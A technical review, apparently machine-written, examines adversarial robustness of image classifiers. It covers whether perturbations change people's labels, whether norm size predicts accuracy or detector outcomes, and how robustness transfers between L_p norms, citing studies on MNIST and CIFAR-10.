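| Attack | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
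| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Two of these rates may be too high. For the L0 attack, the paper also reports that people kept the original label on 34 digits and reached no consensus on 18. Together with the 55 relabelled digits, that makes 107 out of 100. Jacobsen and colleagues, reporting the same study a year earlier, give 48 relabelled digits in their text and 55 in their table. For the automatic L-infinity attack at 0.3, they give 14 and 21. The lower numbers probably follow the 70% rule, and the higher ones probably include every digit whose most common answer changed. Either way, people read about half of the digits in the L0 attack as something else.

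The pixel values help explain the steep rise between 0.3 and 0.4. At a radius of 0.3, new strokes reach a value of 0.3 at most, and unwanted old strokes fade only from 1 to 0.7, so the old digit still stands out more. At 0.4, new strokes can reach 0.4 and old ones can fade to 0.6, and a careful editor can make the new digit stand out more.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether networks agreed with people about the relabelled digits. The table compares this agreement with ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. Binary-ABS is a published defence for MNIST.

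| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The networks with the best scores did worst on the digits that had changed. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because those digits lie further from the originals, which makes a network more likely to change its answer.

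The figures at 0.3 come from only about 21 digits, and they depend on the choice of ordinary network. The ordinary network that Jacobsen and colleagues tested agreed with people on none of the relabelled digits at 0.3, no better than the defended networks. Tramèr and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often. The network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, but it was already worse than an ordinary network at recognising digits whose true label had changed within 0.3.

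A robustness certificate doesn't help with this problem. One published MNIST network came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no L-infinity change up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-made ones, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is often no longer the true label at a radius of 0.4.

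### The trade-off theorem

Tramèr and colleagues also explain why adjusting the radius can't remove both kinds of error. They call a distance aligned with people's labels if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer to it than any image with a different label. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a new label.

In one example, a handwritten 3 becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. If moving the same 3 sideways by one pixel changes 100 pixels, then L0, which counts changed pixels, would be misaligned, because the original 3 would be closer to the 5 than to the shifted 3.

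- If the test radius is below 20, a classifier can pass and still fail on the shifted 3.
- If the radius is 20 or more, a classifier can pass only by calling the 5 a 3.

The same argument works for any misaligned distance, including SSIM and LPIPS. A perfectly aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, we could label every new image correctly by keeping one example of each class and using the label of the nearest example. Conversely, if we had a perfect classifier, we could define an aligned distance as 0 when two images get the same label and 1 when they don't.

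This result matters less for robustness testing than it may seem, because alignment requires every picture of a ship to be closer to every other picture of a ship than to any picture of a truck, and no user of L_p norms claims that. A test is fair as long as its radius is below ε* for the images it includes. How often commonly used radii exceed ε* has to be measured.

### Distances between classes

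Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, seem to show that the usual radii are far too small to change an image's true label. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column of the table gives half the smallest distance in each dataset.

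| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images. Two are copies of the same picture with different labels, and the third is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.

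Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image of a cat by at most r, the new image is at most r from the original and at least 2r − r = r from any image of another class. "Cat" is therefore still the nearest class, apart from possible ties at exactly r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual radius.

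But the proof uses the labels of the original images, not the labels people would give to the images in between. Suppose that images vary only in brightness, that one class has brightness 0.2 and the other 0.8, and that people see the class change at 0.35. The classes are 0.6 apart, so r is 0.3. The nearest-class classifier switches at 0.5, so it mislabels every image between 0.35 and 0.5. It still gets a perfect score, because an image moved from 0.2 to 0.45 is scored using its original label.

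This happens with real images in MNIST. Half the distance between MNIST's classes is 0.369, so the theorem gives a classifier that is perfectly robust at a radius of 0.3. But when a researcher altered digits by hand within that radius, people gave 26% of them a new label. The theorem's classifier would still give all of those digits their old labels.

The gap between classes is empty partly because of how people assemble datasets. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an unlimited number of them might never include the ambiguous digits that an attacker can draw. A classifier can also succeed on this data by using features that have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and it remains useful after L-infinity changes of 0.4. Such features are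 less useful when digits are slightly rotated and shifted. When Tramèr and colleagues added digits like these to the training data, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

Yang and colleagues asked whether a classifier has to lose accuracy on benchmark datasets to become robust. Well-separated classes are good evidence that it doesn't, and none of this refutes that. Yang and colleagues also say that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

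In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove that for any classifier, small changes can move most of the images in a class out of it, as long as the class contains no more than half of all the images that a given number of pixels can form. The theorem also applies to people as classifiers. Most possible images look like static and get no label, so small changes could make most of the images that people do label unrecognisable.

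By Dai and Gifford's L0 formula, changing about 85 of the 3,072 values is enough to change the label of 98% of such images at CIFAR-10's size. They illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute, which alters few pixels but adds an object to any photograph. In L2, the bound doesn't cover changes shorter than about 1.6, three times the usual radius. As p grows, the bound approaches the full range of a pixel, so it is uninformative for L-infinity too. The theorem also counts every image that somebody would label, however noisy, and photographs are a tiny share of those. It rules out a general guarantee that small changes preserve labels, but it doesn't show that an L2 radius of 0.5 or an L-infinity radius of 8/255 is too large to preserve the labels of photographs.

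### People's labels at 8/255

The best evidence at a radius in current use comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The researchers ran AutoAttack on their most robust CIFAR-10 network at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and asked people to label the attacked images it misclassified. They estimate that people would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. They attribute the other 10% to images that no longer fit their original label, such as a picture of a horse that people no longer see as a horse.

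The network scores about 74%, so it misclassifies about 26 images in 100. If people misclassify only images that the network also gets wrong, then about 10 of those 26 are images whose label had become doubtful, and the network's real shortfall is closer to 16 points than 26.

The estimate is rough, and the researchers describe their human study as small. CIFAR-10 pictures are also hard to recognise even when unaltered. In the 2018 studies of Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, people mislabelled 7% to 9% of the unaltered images. A human error rate of 10% on attacked images would therefore mean little without a check that people recognise the clean versions of the same pictures. An image can also stop looking like a horse without looking like anything else, in which case a classifier has no correct answer to give.

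The same researchers also estimated the limit by training networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data. They fitted a formula to the results and extended it to unlimited data and computing power, where robust accuracy levelled off at around 90%. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but the second is extrapolated a long way from networks that score in the low seventies or below.

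It also seems to conflict with a theorem by Yang and colleagues, which implies that a classifier could score 100% at this radius. Both can be right, because the theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training on more data will find it. If a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels, the classifier that scores 100% would be wrong about those images, and a network that learned to see as people do would score only 90%.

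Whether a small-norm change alters what people see also depends on the network used to find it. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) tests the common belief that such changes hardly affect how people categorise objects. Perturbations found using networks trained to be robust strongly and precisely changed the category people saw, while those from ordinary networks didn't. The paper calls these perturbations "wormholes" because each is a short path from one category to a very different one. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they were L2 changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs, of a size that researchers often describe as mostly unnoticeable.

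Images that fool ordinary networks can also mislead people, but in earlier work this happened only when people had very little time to look. With images made by attacking robust networks, people may not find the right category even with extra time.

The 2018 studies did not settle whether a standard attack would ever produce images that mislead people. AutoAttack does when the network is robust enough. Faint noise that means nothing to people can fool a weak network, so its errors at 8/255 are real errors. That noise doesn't fool a robust network, so the attack has to change what people see, for example by making a horse look less like a horse. As networks become more robust, people would also make a larger proportion of the errors measured.

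The counts may also be too low. The wormhole study presents its results as lower bounds because it searched with networks that only approximate human vision. A better model of vision could find label changes that today's attacks miss at the same radius.

### Where the label is safe

The evidence supports different verdicts for different images and norms:

| Images and norm | Radius | Does the true label survive? |
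|---|---|---|
| Any photograph, L-infinity | 1/255 | Yes, because nobody can see the change |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | Probably for most images, but without a direct test of labels |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 16/255 | Not always |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | For about 90% of images under a strong attack on a robust network |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 25/255 to 32/255 | No |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | Probably, but without a direct test of labels |
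| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | No |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.3 | Not for about a quarter of digits altered by hand |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.4 | No |
| MNIST, L0 | about 26 pixels | Not for about half of the digits |

The ImageNet figure of 16/255 comes from an example that Tramèr and colleagues cite, in which a pattern of that size makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size makes no important difference. They also cite evidence that changes of 32/255 can alter the true class of a CIFAR-10 image, although some defences aim for robustness at that radius.

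The L2 radius of 0.5 seems less likely to change the true label than the L∞ radius of 8/255, because changing every value by 8/255 moves the image more than three times as far in L2 distance. This is a reason to expect few label changes, but not proof, because an L2 attacker can concentrate the change on the few pixels that matter most.

Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so no single radius suits a whole dataset. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, most of the measured errors are still real mistakes, even for the best network. If a network scored well above 90% at that radius, people would need to relabel the attacked images before anyone could call the extra points an improvement.

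## Whether the size of a perturbation predicts accuracy under it

Two changes of the same size may reduce a classifier's accuracy by noticeably different amounts, even if the original label is still correct for every altered image. An example simple enough to work out by hand shows this.

### Equal size, unequal harm

Consider a classifier that scores a CIFAR-10 image by adding up its 3,072 values and subtracting a constant. It answers "day" if the score is positive and "night" otherwise, and it gives a certain daytime photograph a score of 10.

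An attacker who lowers each of the n = 3,072 values by ε lowers the score by 3,072ε. If a coin toss instead decides whether each value rises or falls by ε, most of the changes cancel out. Let s₁, …, s_n be the tosses, each +1 or −1, so that the score moves by ε(s₁ + … + s_n). Squaring the sum gives n terms sᵢ², each equal to 1, and products of two different tosses, which average zero. The mean square of the shift is therefore nε², and a typical shift is √n · ε, or about 55ε. The attacker's shift is √n, or about 55, times as large.

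| Change to every value | Score shift if all values fall | Typical score shift with random signs | Chance that random signs flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 12 | 0.2 | practically none |
| 8/255 | 96 | 1.7 | less than one in 100 million |
| 46/255 | 554 | 10 | about 16% |

The attacker changes the classifier's answer at every perturbation size in the table. At 8/255, the classifier would certainly get this photograph wrong under attack but almost certainly get it right under random noise.

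The two perturbations have the same L_p norm for every p, because both change all 3,072 values by exactly ε and the norm ignores signs. The norms are still equal if exactly half of the values rise and half fall, even though the score then doesn't change.

For a linear classifier with n weights w, the worst L-infinity change of size ε moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, while changing every input by ε with random signs typically moves it by ε‖w‖₂. The ratio between the two ranges from 1, when only one weight differs from zero, to √n, when all weights are equal in magnitude. In L2, the worst change of length r points along w and moves the score by r‖w‖₂, while a change of the same length in a random direction typically moves it by r‖w‖₂/√n, so the ratio is √n for any weights. This is the reasoning behind Fawzi and colleagues' result on linear classifiers and random noise.

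Which of two changes of the same size is more harmful depends on the classifier. For the day-and-night classifier, the most harmful change is making the picture darker, which may not look like an attack. If half of the weights were −1, darkening every pixel equally would leave the score unchanged, and the most harmful change would be a pattern of lighter and darker pixels.

For a single kind of change, size is much more informative. Suppose the change is Gaussian noise with a typical L2 length of L. A linear classifier then errs with probability

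Φ(−d√n / L),

where d is the L2 distance from the image to the boundary between the classes, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a point. For the daytime photograph, d is 10/55.4 = 0.18. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, noise of length 5 causes an error 2% of the time, noise of length 10 causes one 16% of the time, and noise of length 20 does so 31% of the time. An attacker needs a length of just 0.18. We can also use the formula in reverse, since the error rate at one noise level gives d, and d gives the size of the smallest successful attack. So even here, harm under one kind of change can predict harm under another, but only by a calculation that takes the kind into account.

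### Random noise on trained networks

A neural network is close to linear only for small changes to its input, so researchers have to measure how it responds to larger ones. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) measured this with noise drawn at random from L_p balls, for nine values of p from 0 to infinity. The L-infinity noise adds a random number between −ε and ε to each value in the image. The L0 noise sets a given share of the values to 0 or 1.

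The researchers used two sets of noise. The first contains six kinds that they judged almost invisible after looking at a small sample of images, including L2 noise of size 0.5 and L-infinity noise of size 0.01. The second covers all nine values of p at ten sizes each, up to 5 for L2 and 0.15 (about 38/255) for L-infinity. They also tested the networks on 19 everyday corruptions, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

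The table shows results for DenseNet, one of their three network designs, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The attack row uses the conventionally trained network on RobustBench.

| Change to the images | L2 length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, DenseNet | 0 | 94.6% |
| Six faint random noises, DenseNet | about 0.3 to 0.6 | 93.7% |
| Nine random noises at ten sizes, DenseNet | up to about 5 for most of them | 71.8% |
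| 19 everyday corruptions, DenseNet | varies | 74.6% |
| None, RobustBench network | 0 | 94.8% |
| L-infinity attack at 8/255, RobustBench network | at most 1.74 | 0% |

An attack with a norm of at most 1.74 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise that often had a larger norm left most answers correct. The attack and the noise were tested on different networks, but these are almost equally accurate on unaltered images, and a difference in design could hardly explain an accuracy gap of more than 70 percentage points.

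Even the faint noise raised the DenseNet's error from 5.37% to about 6.3%, a relative increase of 17.2%. Siedel and colleagues use this relative increase as a score and recommend it as a minimum check on a classifier. The score can be misleading when two networks start from different error rates. A DenseNet trained with RandAugment, which applies random edits to the training images, had a larger relative increase of 19.0%, but its error under the noise was lower, about 5.5%, because it had started lower.

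Among types of random noise, L2 length seems to predict the loss of accuracy well. Siedel and colleagues chose the noise sizes by hand, partly so that noise from the different norms would reduce a standard network's accuracy by comparable amounts. They give each size in its own norm, but we can convert them to L2. In L-infinity noise of size ε, each change is uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, so its mean square is ε²/3. Over 3,072 values, the L2 length is therefore ε√(3,072/3), or 32ε.

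| Random noise | Largest size tested on CIFAR-10 | Approximate L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 200 | 5.1 |
| L2 | 5 | 5.0 |
| L10 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| L-infinity | 0.15 | 4.8 |
| L0 | 12% of values | 11 |

The first four sizes have almost the same L2 length, though the numbers look unrelated. L0 noise has a greater length, about 11 if the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 369 of them are set to 0 or 1. A standard network therefore seems to withstand about twice as much L2 change when it is concentrated in a few values. This comparison is only approximate, because the sizes were chosen by judging which did "comparable" harm, and at the smallest sizes the lengths differ by a factor of about two.

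The training experiments also suggest that most of these noises act as the same kind of change. Training a network on noise from any norm except L0 made it better at handling noise from all the others except L0. Siedel and colleagues attribute this to where the noisy images lie. Samples from similar norms, such as L1 and L2, mostly fall in the same region around the original image, but random L0 noise almost never falls in the region that L2 noise covers.

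On CIFAR-100, training a DenseNet on L2 noise of size up to 2.5 cut its average error on the nine random noises from 53.7% to 35.1%, but didn't help with everyday corruptions other than noise. Its average error on the 15 corruptions that don't involve pixel noise went from 46.2% to 46.4%. The test images, and therefore the sizes of the changes to them, were the same before and after training, so a rule based on size alone could not have predicted that accuracy would improve under the random noises but not under the other corruptions.

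### Everyday corruptions of growing severity

Corruption benchmarks allow a direct comparison of size and harm because each corruption comes at five levels of severity. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) mainly studied training, but they also measured how far the corrupted images were from the originals. For each corruption, they checked how closely this distance correlated, across the five levels, with the error of a network with standard training.

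LPIPS, the distance based on a neural network's activations, tracked the error better than L2 for every type of corruption except noise. The exception makes sense because the L2 length of a given kind of noise grows in proportion to its strength, so L2 measures the severity almost directly. Blur, fog and distortion also change which pixels differ and how the differences are arranged, and L2 does not depend on the arrangement.

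Elastic distortion, which bends an image as if it were printed on rubber, is the clearest case where L2 distance fails to predict accuracy. The average L2 distance from the original images fell from 7.37 to 4.76 as the severity increased. If the network's error rises with severity, as the levels are meant to ensure, then the images closest to the originals in L2 distance are the hardest to classify.

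The L2 size of a geometric change depends mostly on how many edges move onto pixels of a different brightness. Sliding a picture of an animal sideways moves every edge but preserves every shape. Bending only the part that contains the animal's head moves fewer edges, so it may have a smaller L2 size, but it could do more to hide what the animal is.

Corruptions of similar size can also differ in how much they lower accuracy, as fog and brightening do in Kireev and colleagues' measurements. Brightening adds roughly the same amount to every pixel, so it preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels except where pixels reach the maximum value. Fog also reduces the contrast between the object and its background. Muthukumar and colleagues' rose hip photographs similarly show four very different changes of equal L-infinity size.

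The correlations call for some caution because each is based on only five levels of severity. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and almost any two quantities that rise together come close to that. For instance, if the distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the error rates are 5%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 20%, the correlation is 0.93, although more than half of the rise in error comes between the last two levels.

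A high correlation within each corruption also doesn't show that distance predicts error across corruptions. Suppose the distances are again 1 to 5, and error rises in even steps from 2% to 10% under blur and from 12% to 60% under fog. Distance and error correlate perfectly in both cases, but someone who knows only that an image has moved a distance of 5 can't tell whether to expect an error rate of 10% or 60%.

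LPIPS may also succeed for a reason that has little to do with human vision. It takes its activations from a network trained to classify images, so it may ignore the same changes that other classifiers ignore. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) provides some evidence of this. The paper compares LPIPS with PIM, a distance it introduces, and with MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales. The test images come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs.

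The three distances use different scales, so the researchers converted them to a common one. For each corrupted photograph, they looked for the amount of Gaussian noise that, when added to the original, would move it the same distance. Fog matched less noise under LPIPS than under the other two distances, and the researchers, judging by eye, thought LPIPS was too insensitive to fog. They suspect this is because a classifier's features ought to be unaffected by changes in overall lighting.

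If that is right, a distance can predict a classifier's errors well because it differs from human judgement on the same images as the classifier does. LPIPS would still be useful for forecasting accuracy. But the forecast would use one network's behaviour to predict another's, so it couldn't show that networks make more errors on images that look more different to people. Tests on fog alone also can't show how much of LPIPS's advantage over L2 comes from this overlap.

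### Predicting what a detector will do

Some defences try to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether the size of a perturbation predicts if a detector will catch it. They took the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, left out those their classifier got wrong, and attacked the rest with ten methods in 222 configurations. They kept only the 18,062 altered images that fooled the classifier.

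The classifier was therefore wrong about every image in the study, whatever the size of the change, so the results can't show how size affects a classifier's accuracy. Puccetti and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their evidence bears on the related question of whether a defence responds the same way to changes of equal size.

They used two detectors. MagNet builds a cleaned-up copy of the image and raises an alarm if the copy is too far from the original. Squeezer simplifies the image in several ways and raises an alarm if the classifier's output changes too much. Two pairs of images show that their answers don't depend only on the norms:

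| Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 477.5 | 10.72 | 0.682 | missed it |
| Basic iterative method | 478.1 | 10.73 | 0.673 | caught it |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 1,793.8 | 33.87 | 0.867 | caught it |
| Elastic net attack | 1,795.8 | 33.87 | 0.864 | missed it |

All four attacks changed all 3,072 values, so L0 doesn't separate them either. But the changes are very large. An L2 norm of 33.87 is 68 times the usual radius, and an L1 norm of about 1,794 means that the average value moved by 0.58, more than half its range. The pairs prove that equal norms can lead to opposite answers, but not that this often happens with small perturbations.

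Puccetti and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, to predict each detector's answer. Its only inputs were measures of the perturbation, including L0, L1, L2, L-infinity and eight image-quality metrics, which engineers use to assess damage from processing or compression. They used about two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing.

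| What the forest knew | MagNet's answer predicted | Squeezer's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| L-infinity | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| L2 | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| L1 | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| All four norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight quality metrics | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| All twelve measures | 93.7% | 94.7% |

The value of 83.3% accuracy depends on how often the detector raises the alarm. If MagNet caught 80% of the images, a forest that always predicted "caught" would be right 80% of the time. Puccetti and colleagues don't report this base rate, but it can be roughly bounded from the L0 results. Many attacks change nearly every value, which makes L0 a poor predictor. A forest given only L0 should still learn to give the more common answer, so its accuracy suggests that the base rate is no higher than about 70% for MagNet and 73% for Squeezer. At a base rate of 70% for MagNet, L2 alone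 corrects a bit less than half of the errors that always guessing the common answer would make, and the full set of measures corrects about four fifths.

Combining norms helps because together they describe the shape of a perturbation as well as its size. If two perturbations have the same L2 norm but different L-infinity norms, the one with the larger L-infinity norm concentrates more of its change in a few values. It is less clear whether the quality metrics add an entirely different kind of information. Mean squared error is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, so it contains the same information as L2. Two other metrics divide a similar error by the brightness of the image. PSNR-B, the best single metric for both detectors at 85.2% and 88.2%, is also based on squared error. Part of the quality metrics' success therefore comes from measuring L2, with some adjustment for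 the image.

The test may also have been too easy. The 18,062 images come from fewer than 100 photographs and 222 configurations, so many are versions of the same photograph, altered by the same method with slightly different settings. Unless the split kept all versions of a photograph together, the forest could have trained on near-copies of its test images.

In a stricter test, Puccetti and colleagues left one attack method out of training entirely and then had the forest predict the detectors' outputs on it. Accuracy, averaged over the ten methods, was about 79% for MagNet and 78% for Squeezer. It reached 100% for the basic iterative method but only 40.4% and 31.9% for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A forest that uses twelve measures of a perturbation can therefore predict very well for familiar attacks and still predict badly for a new one,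 which is the case testers usually worry about.

### A minimum, not a forecast

Within one kind of change, accuracy usually falls as the size of the change grows. For a linear classifier, this always holds when an image moves further along a harmful direction, because the score keeps moving the same way. It may not hold for a neural network on a single image. Suppose a network recognises a ship at every brightness except between 0.40 and 0.45. If the picture starts at 0.35, brightening it by 0.07 causes an error, but brightening it by 0.15 doesn't. Averaging over thousands of images smooths out most of these reversals. Averaging doesn't help when a single name covers several changes at once, as may be the case with elastic distortion.

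Even for one kind of change, the relation between size and accuracy has to be measured for each classifier. Siedel and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on varied image edits and on the same nine kinds of noise used in the tests. Its average error on those tests was 6.6%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary DenseNet.

Defenders of L_p norms can fairly reply that they meant a radius only to set a minimum accuracy for changes inside the ball, whether an attacker, a faulty sensor or chance produced them, and not to forecast accuracy in fog. For example, the leading L2 network on RobustBench should classify about 85% or more of its test images correctly under any mixture of noise, blur and distortion with an L2 length of at most 0.5, unless the attacks used to test it missed some errors.

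Accuracy in practice can be far above this minimum, as the results for ordinary networks under attack and under random noise show. The minimum also applies only inside the ball. The elastic distortions that Kireev and colleagues measured have average L2 lengths of 4.76 or more, over nine times the usual radius of 0.5, so a score at that radius sets no minimum for them. A classifier that does well in the ball may also do well on such images, but the size of the change is no reason to expect it.

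## Whether robustness in one norm carries over to other perturbations

An L_p robustness score covers only perturbations up to a fixed size in one norm. People who use a classifier rarely control how its inputs will change, so they need to know how far robustness in that norm extends to other norms, and to changes such as rotation or fog that no L_p norm describes well.

### What the inequalities guarantee

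Robustness in one norm mathematically guarantees little robustness to other perturbations. The L-infinity size of a change is never greater than its L2 size, so a classifier that is robust at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) is guaranteed to be robust in L2 only up to that same radius, far below the usual 0.5.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* gives the inequality correctly in an equation but later prints it reversed, as ‖x‖_p ≤ ‖x‖_∞. The reversed version fails for the change (0.3, 0.4), which has an L2 length of 0.5 and an L-infinity size of 0.4. The paper concludes that robustness in L-infinity implies robustness in any other L_p norm. This follows from the correct version, but only if the radius is the same number in both norms.

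### Two classifiers that swap places

A better score in one norm doesn't guarantee a better score in another. Suppose two linear classifiers label photographs of CIFAR-10's size as "day" or "night". Classifier A labels a photograph "day" if the blue value of one pixel in the sky is above 0.5. Classifier B labels it "day" if the average of all 3,072 values is above 0.5. In every test photograph, the blue value is 0.2 away from the threshold and the average is 0.01 away, both on the correct side.

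To fool classifier A, an attacker has to move one value by 0.2, which is a change of 0.2 in both the L∞ and L2 norms. To fool classifier B, the attacker can move all 3,072 values by 0.01 each, which is a change of 0.01 in L∞ but 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, in L2.

| Classifier | Smallest L-infinity change that fools it | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Smallest L2 change that fools it | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
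|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one value | 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 | 0% |
| B, average | 0.01 | 0% | 0.55 | 100% |

At the usual radii, A is perfect in L-infinity and useless in L2, and B is the reverse.

In *Adversarial examples and where to find them*, the first version of their paper on comparing classifiers, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove that a linear classifier's robustness curves have the same shape in every L_p norm and differ only in scale. The L2 curve is the L-infinity curve stretched by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is the list of weights. This factor is 1 for classifier A and about 55 for B, so which of them is more robust can depend on the norm.

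When the boundary between two classes is curved, the shape of the robust error curve can depend on the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* uses a parabola as the boundary and places every data point at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 robust error therefore jumps from 0% to 100% at a perturbation size of 1. The same points lie at various L-infinity distances from the boundary, so the L-infinity robust error rises in steps.

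### A guarantee for every norm at once

A guarantee in two norms is much stronger than a guarantee in one. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) take a classifier that is correct within an L1 radius ε₁ and an L-infinity radius ε_∞ of an image, and derive what this implies for the norms in between.

Suppose a classifier of four-value images is robust to any change with an L1 size of up to ε₁ = 2 or an L-infinity size of up to ε_∞ = 1. The standard inequalities between norms, applied to each guarantee separately, give an L2 radius of 1. But a change outside both balls must have an L1 size above 2 and an L-infinity size above 1. The smallest such change in L2 is just beyond (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the two guarantees together give an L2 radius of about 1.15.

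A linear classifier does better still. Its boundary is flat, and a flat boundary that cuts through neither ball can't cut through the space between them either. The closest it can come to the image is an L2 distance of 1.41, where it touches the point (1, 1, 0, 0). If ε₁/ε_∞ is a whole number, the guaranteed radius for any p is

ε_p = ε₁^(1/p) · ε_∞^(1 − 1/p),

and other ratios need only a small correction. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels. With the radii that Croce and Hein use for CIFAR-10, 2 in L1 and 2/255 in L-infinity, the separate inequalities guarantee an L2 radius of 0.036, the two balls together guarantee 0.037, and the formula for flat boundaries guarantees 0.125.

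A ReLU network, a common kind of neural network, divides the space of inputs into regions and behaves linearly inside each one. In each of the two norms, Croce and Hein measure how far an image is from the edge of its region and from the boundary between classes. They then apply the formula to the smaller distance in each norm. They also add a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes the edges and boundaries away from the training images in both norms.

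They then tested small networks against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, counting an image as correct only if the network withstood all three. The CIFAR-10 radii were 2, 0.1 and 2/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, all three norms | Certified accuracy, all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 11.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 72.9% | 47.5% | 0% |
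| Adversarial, L2 | 74.2% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial, all three norms | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Margin penalty, L2 only | 59.1% | 27.1% | 2.0% |
| MMR-Universal | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

MMR-Universal is the only method in the table with a substantial guarantee across the norms, and its certified accuracy is within a percentage point of its accuracy under attack. But it misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered images, and the L2 and L-infinity radii are only a fifth and a quarter, respectively, of those on RobustBench. Adversarial training against L-infinity alone was the most robust method in the table under attack, ahead even of training against all three norms. Attacks suggest that it also protects against perturbations in the other norms, but nobody has proved this.

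### When protection in one norm costs protection in another

In some classification problems, a classifier can be robust in one norm or another, but not both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and d weak features, each a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. Each weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the class, but their sum predicts it well. With d = 3,072 and α = 2, η is 0.036, and a classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time.

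An L-infinity attacker can reverse all the weak features by shifting each one by 2η, or 0.072. That combined shift has an L1 norm of 222, but an L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature with a shift of only 2.

An L-infinity attacker can shift the weak features of an input from class +1 to look like those of class −1, while its strong feature still points to +1. An L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of an input from class −1 to point to +1. The two attacked inputs follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time.

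Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They warn that real data are much more complicated than the theorem assumes, so it shows that a trade-off can exist but doesn't establish one for photographs.

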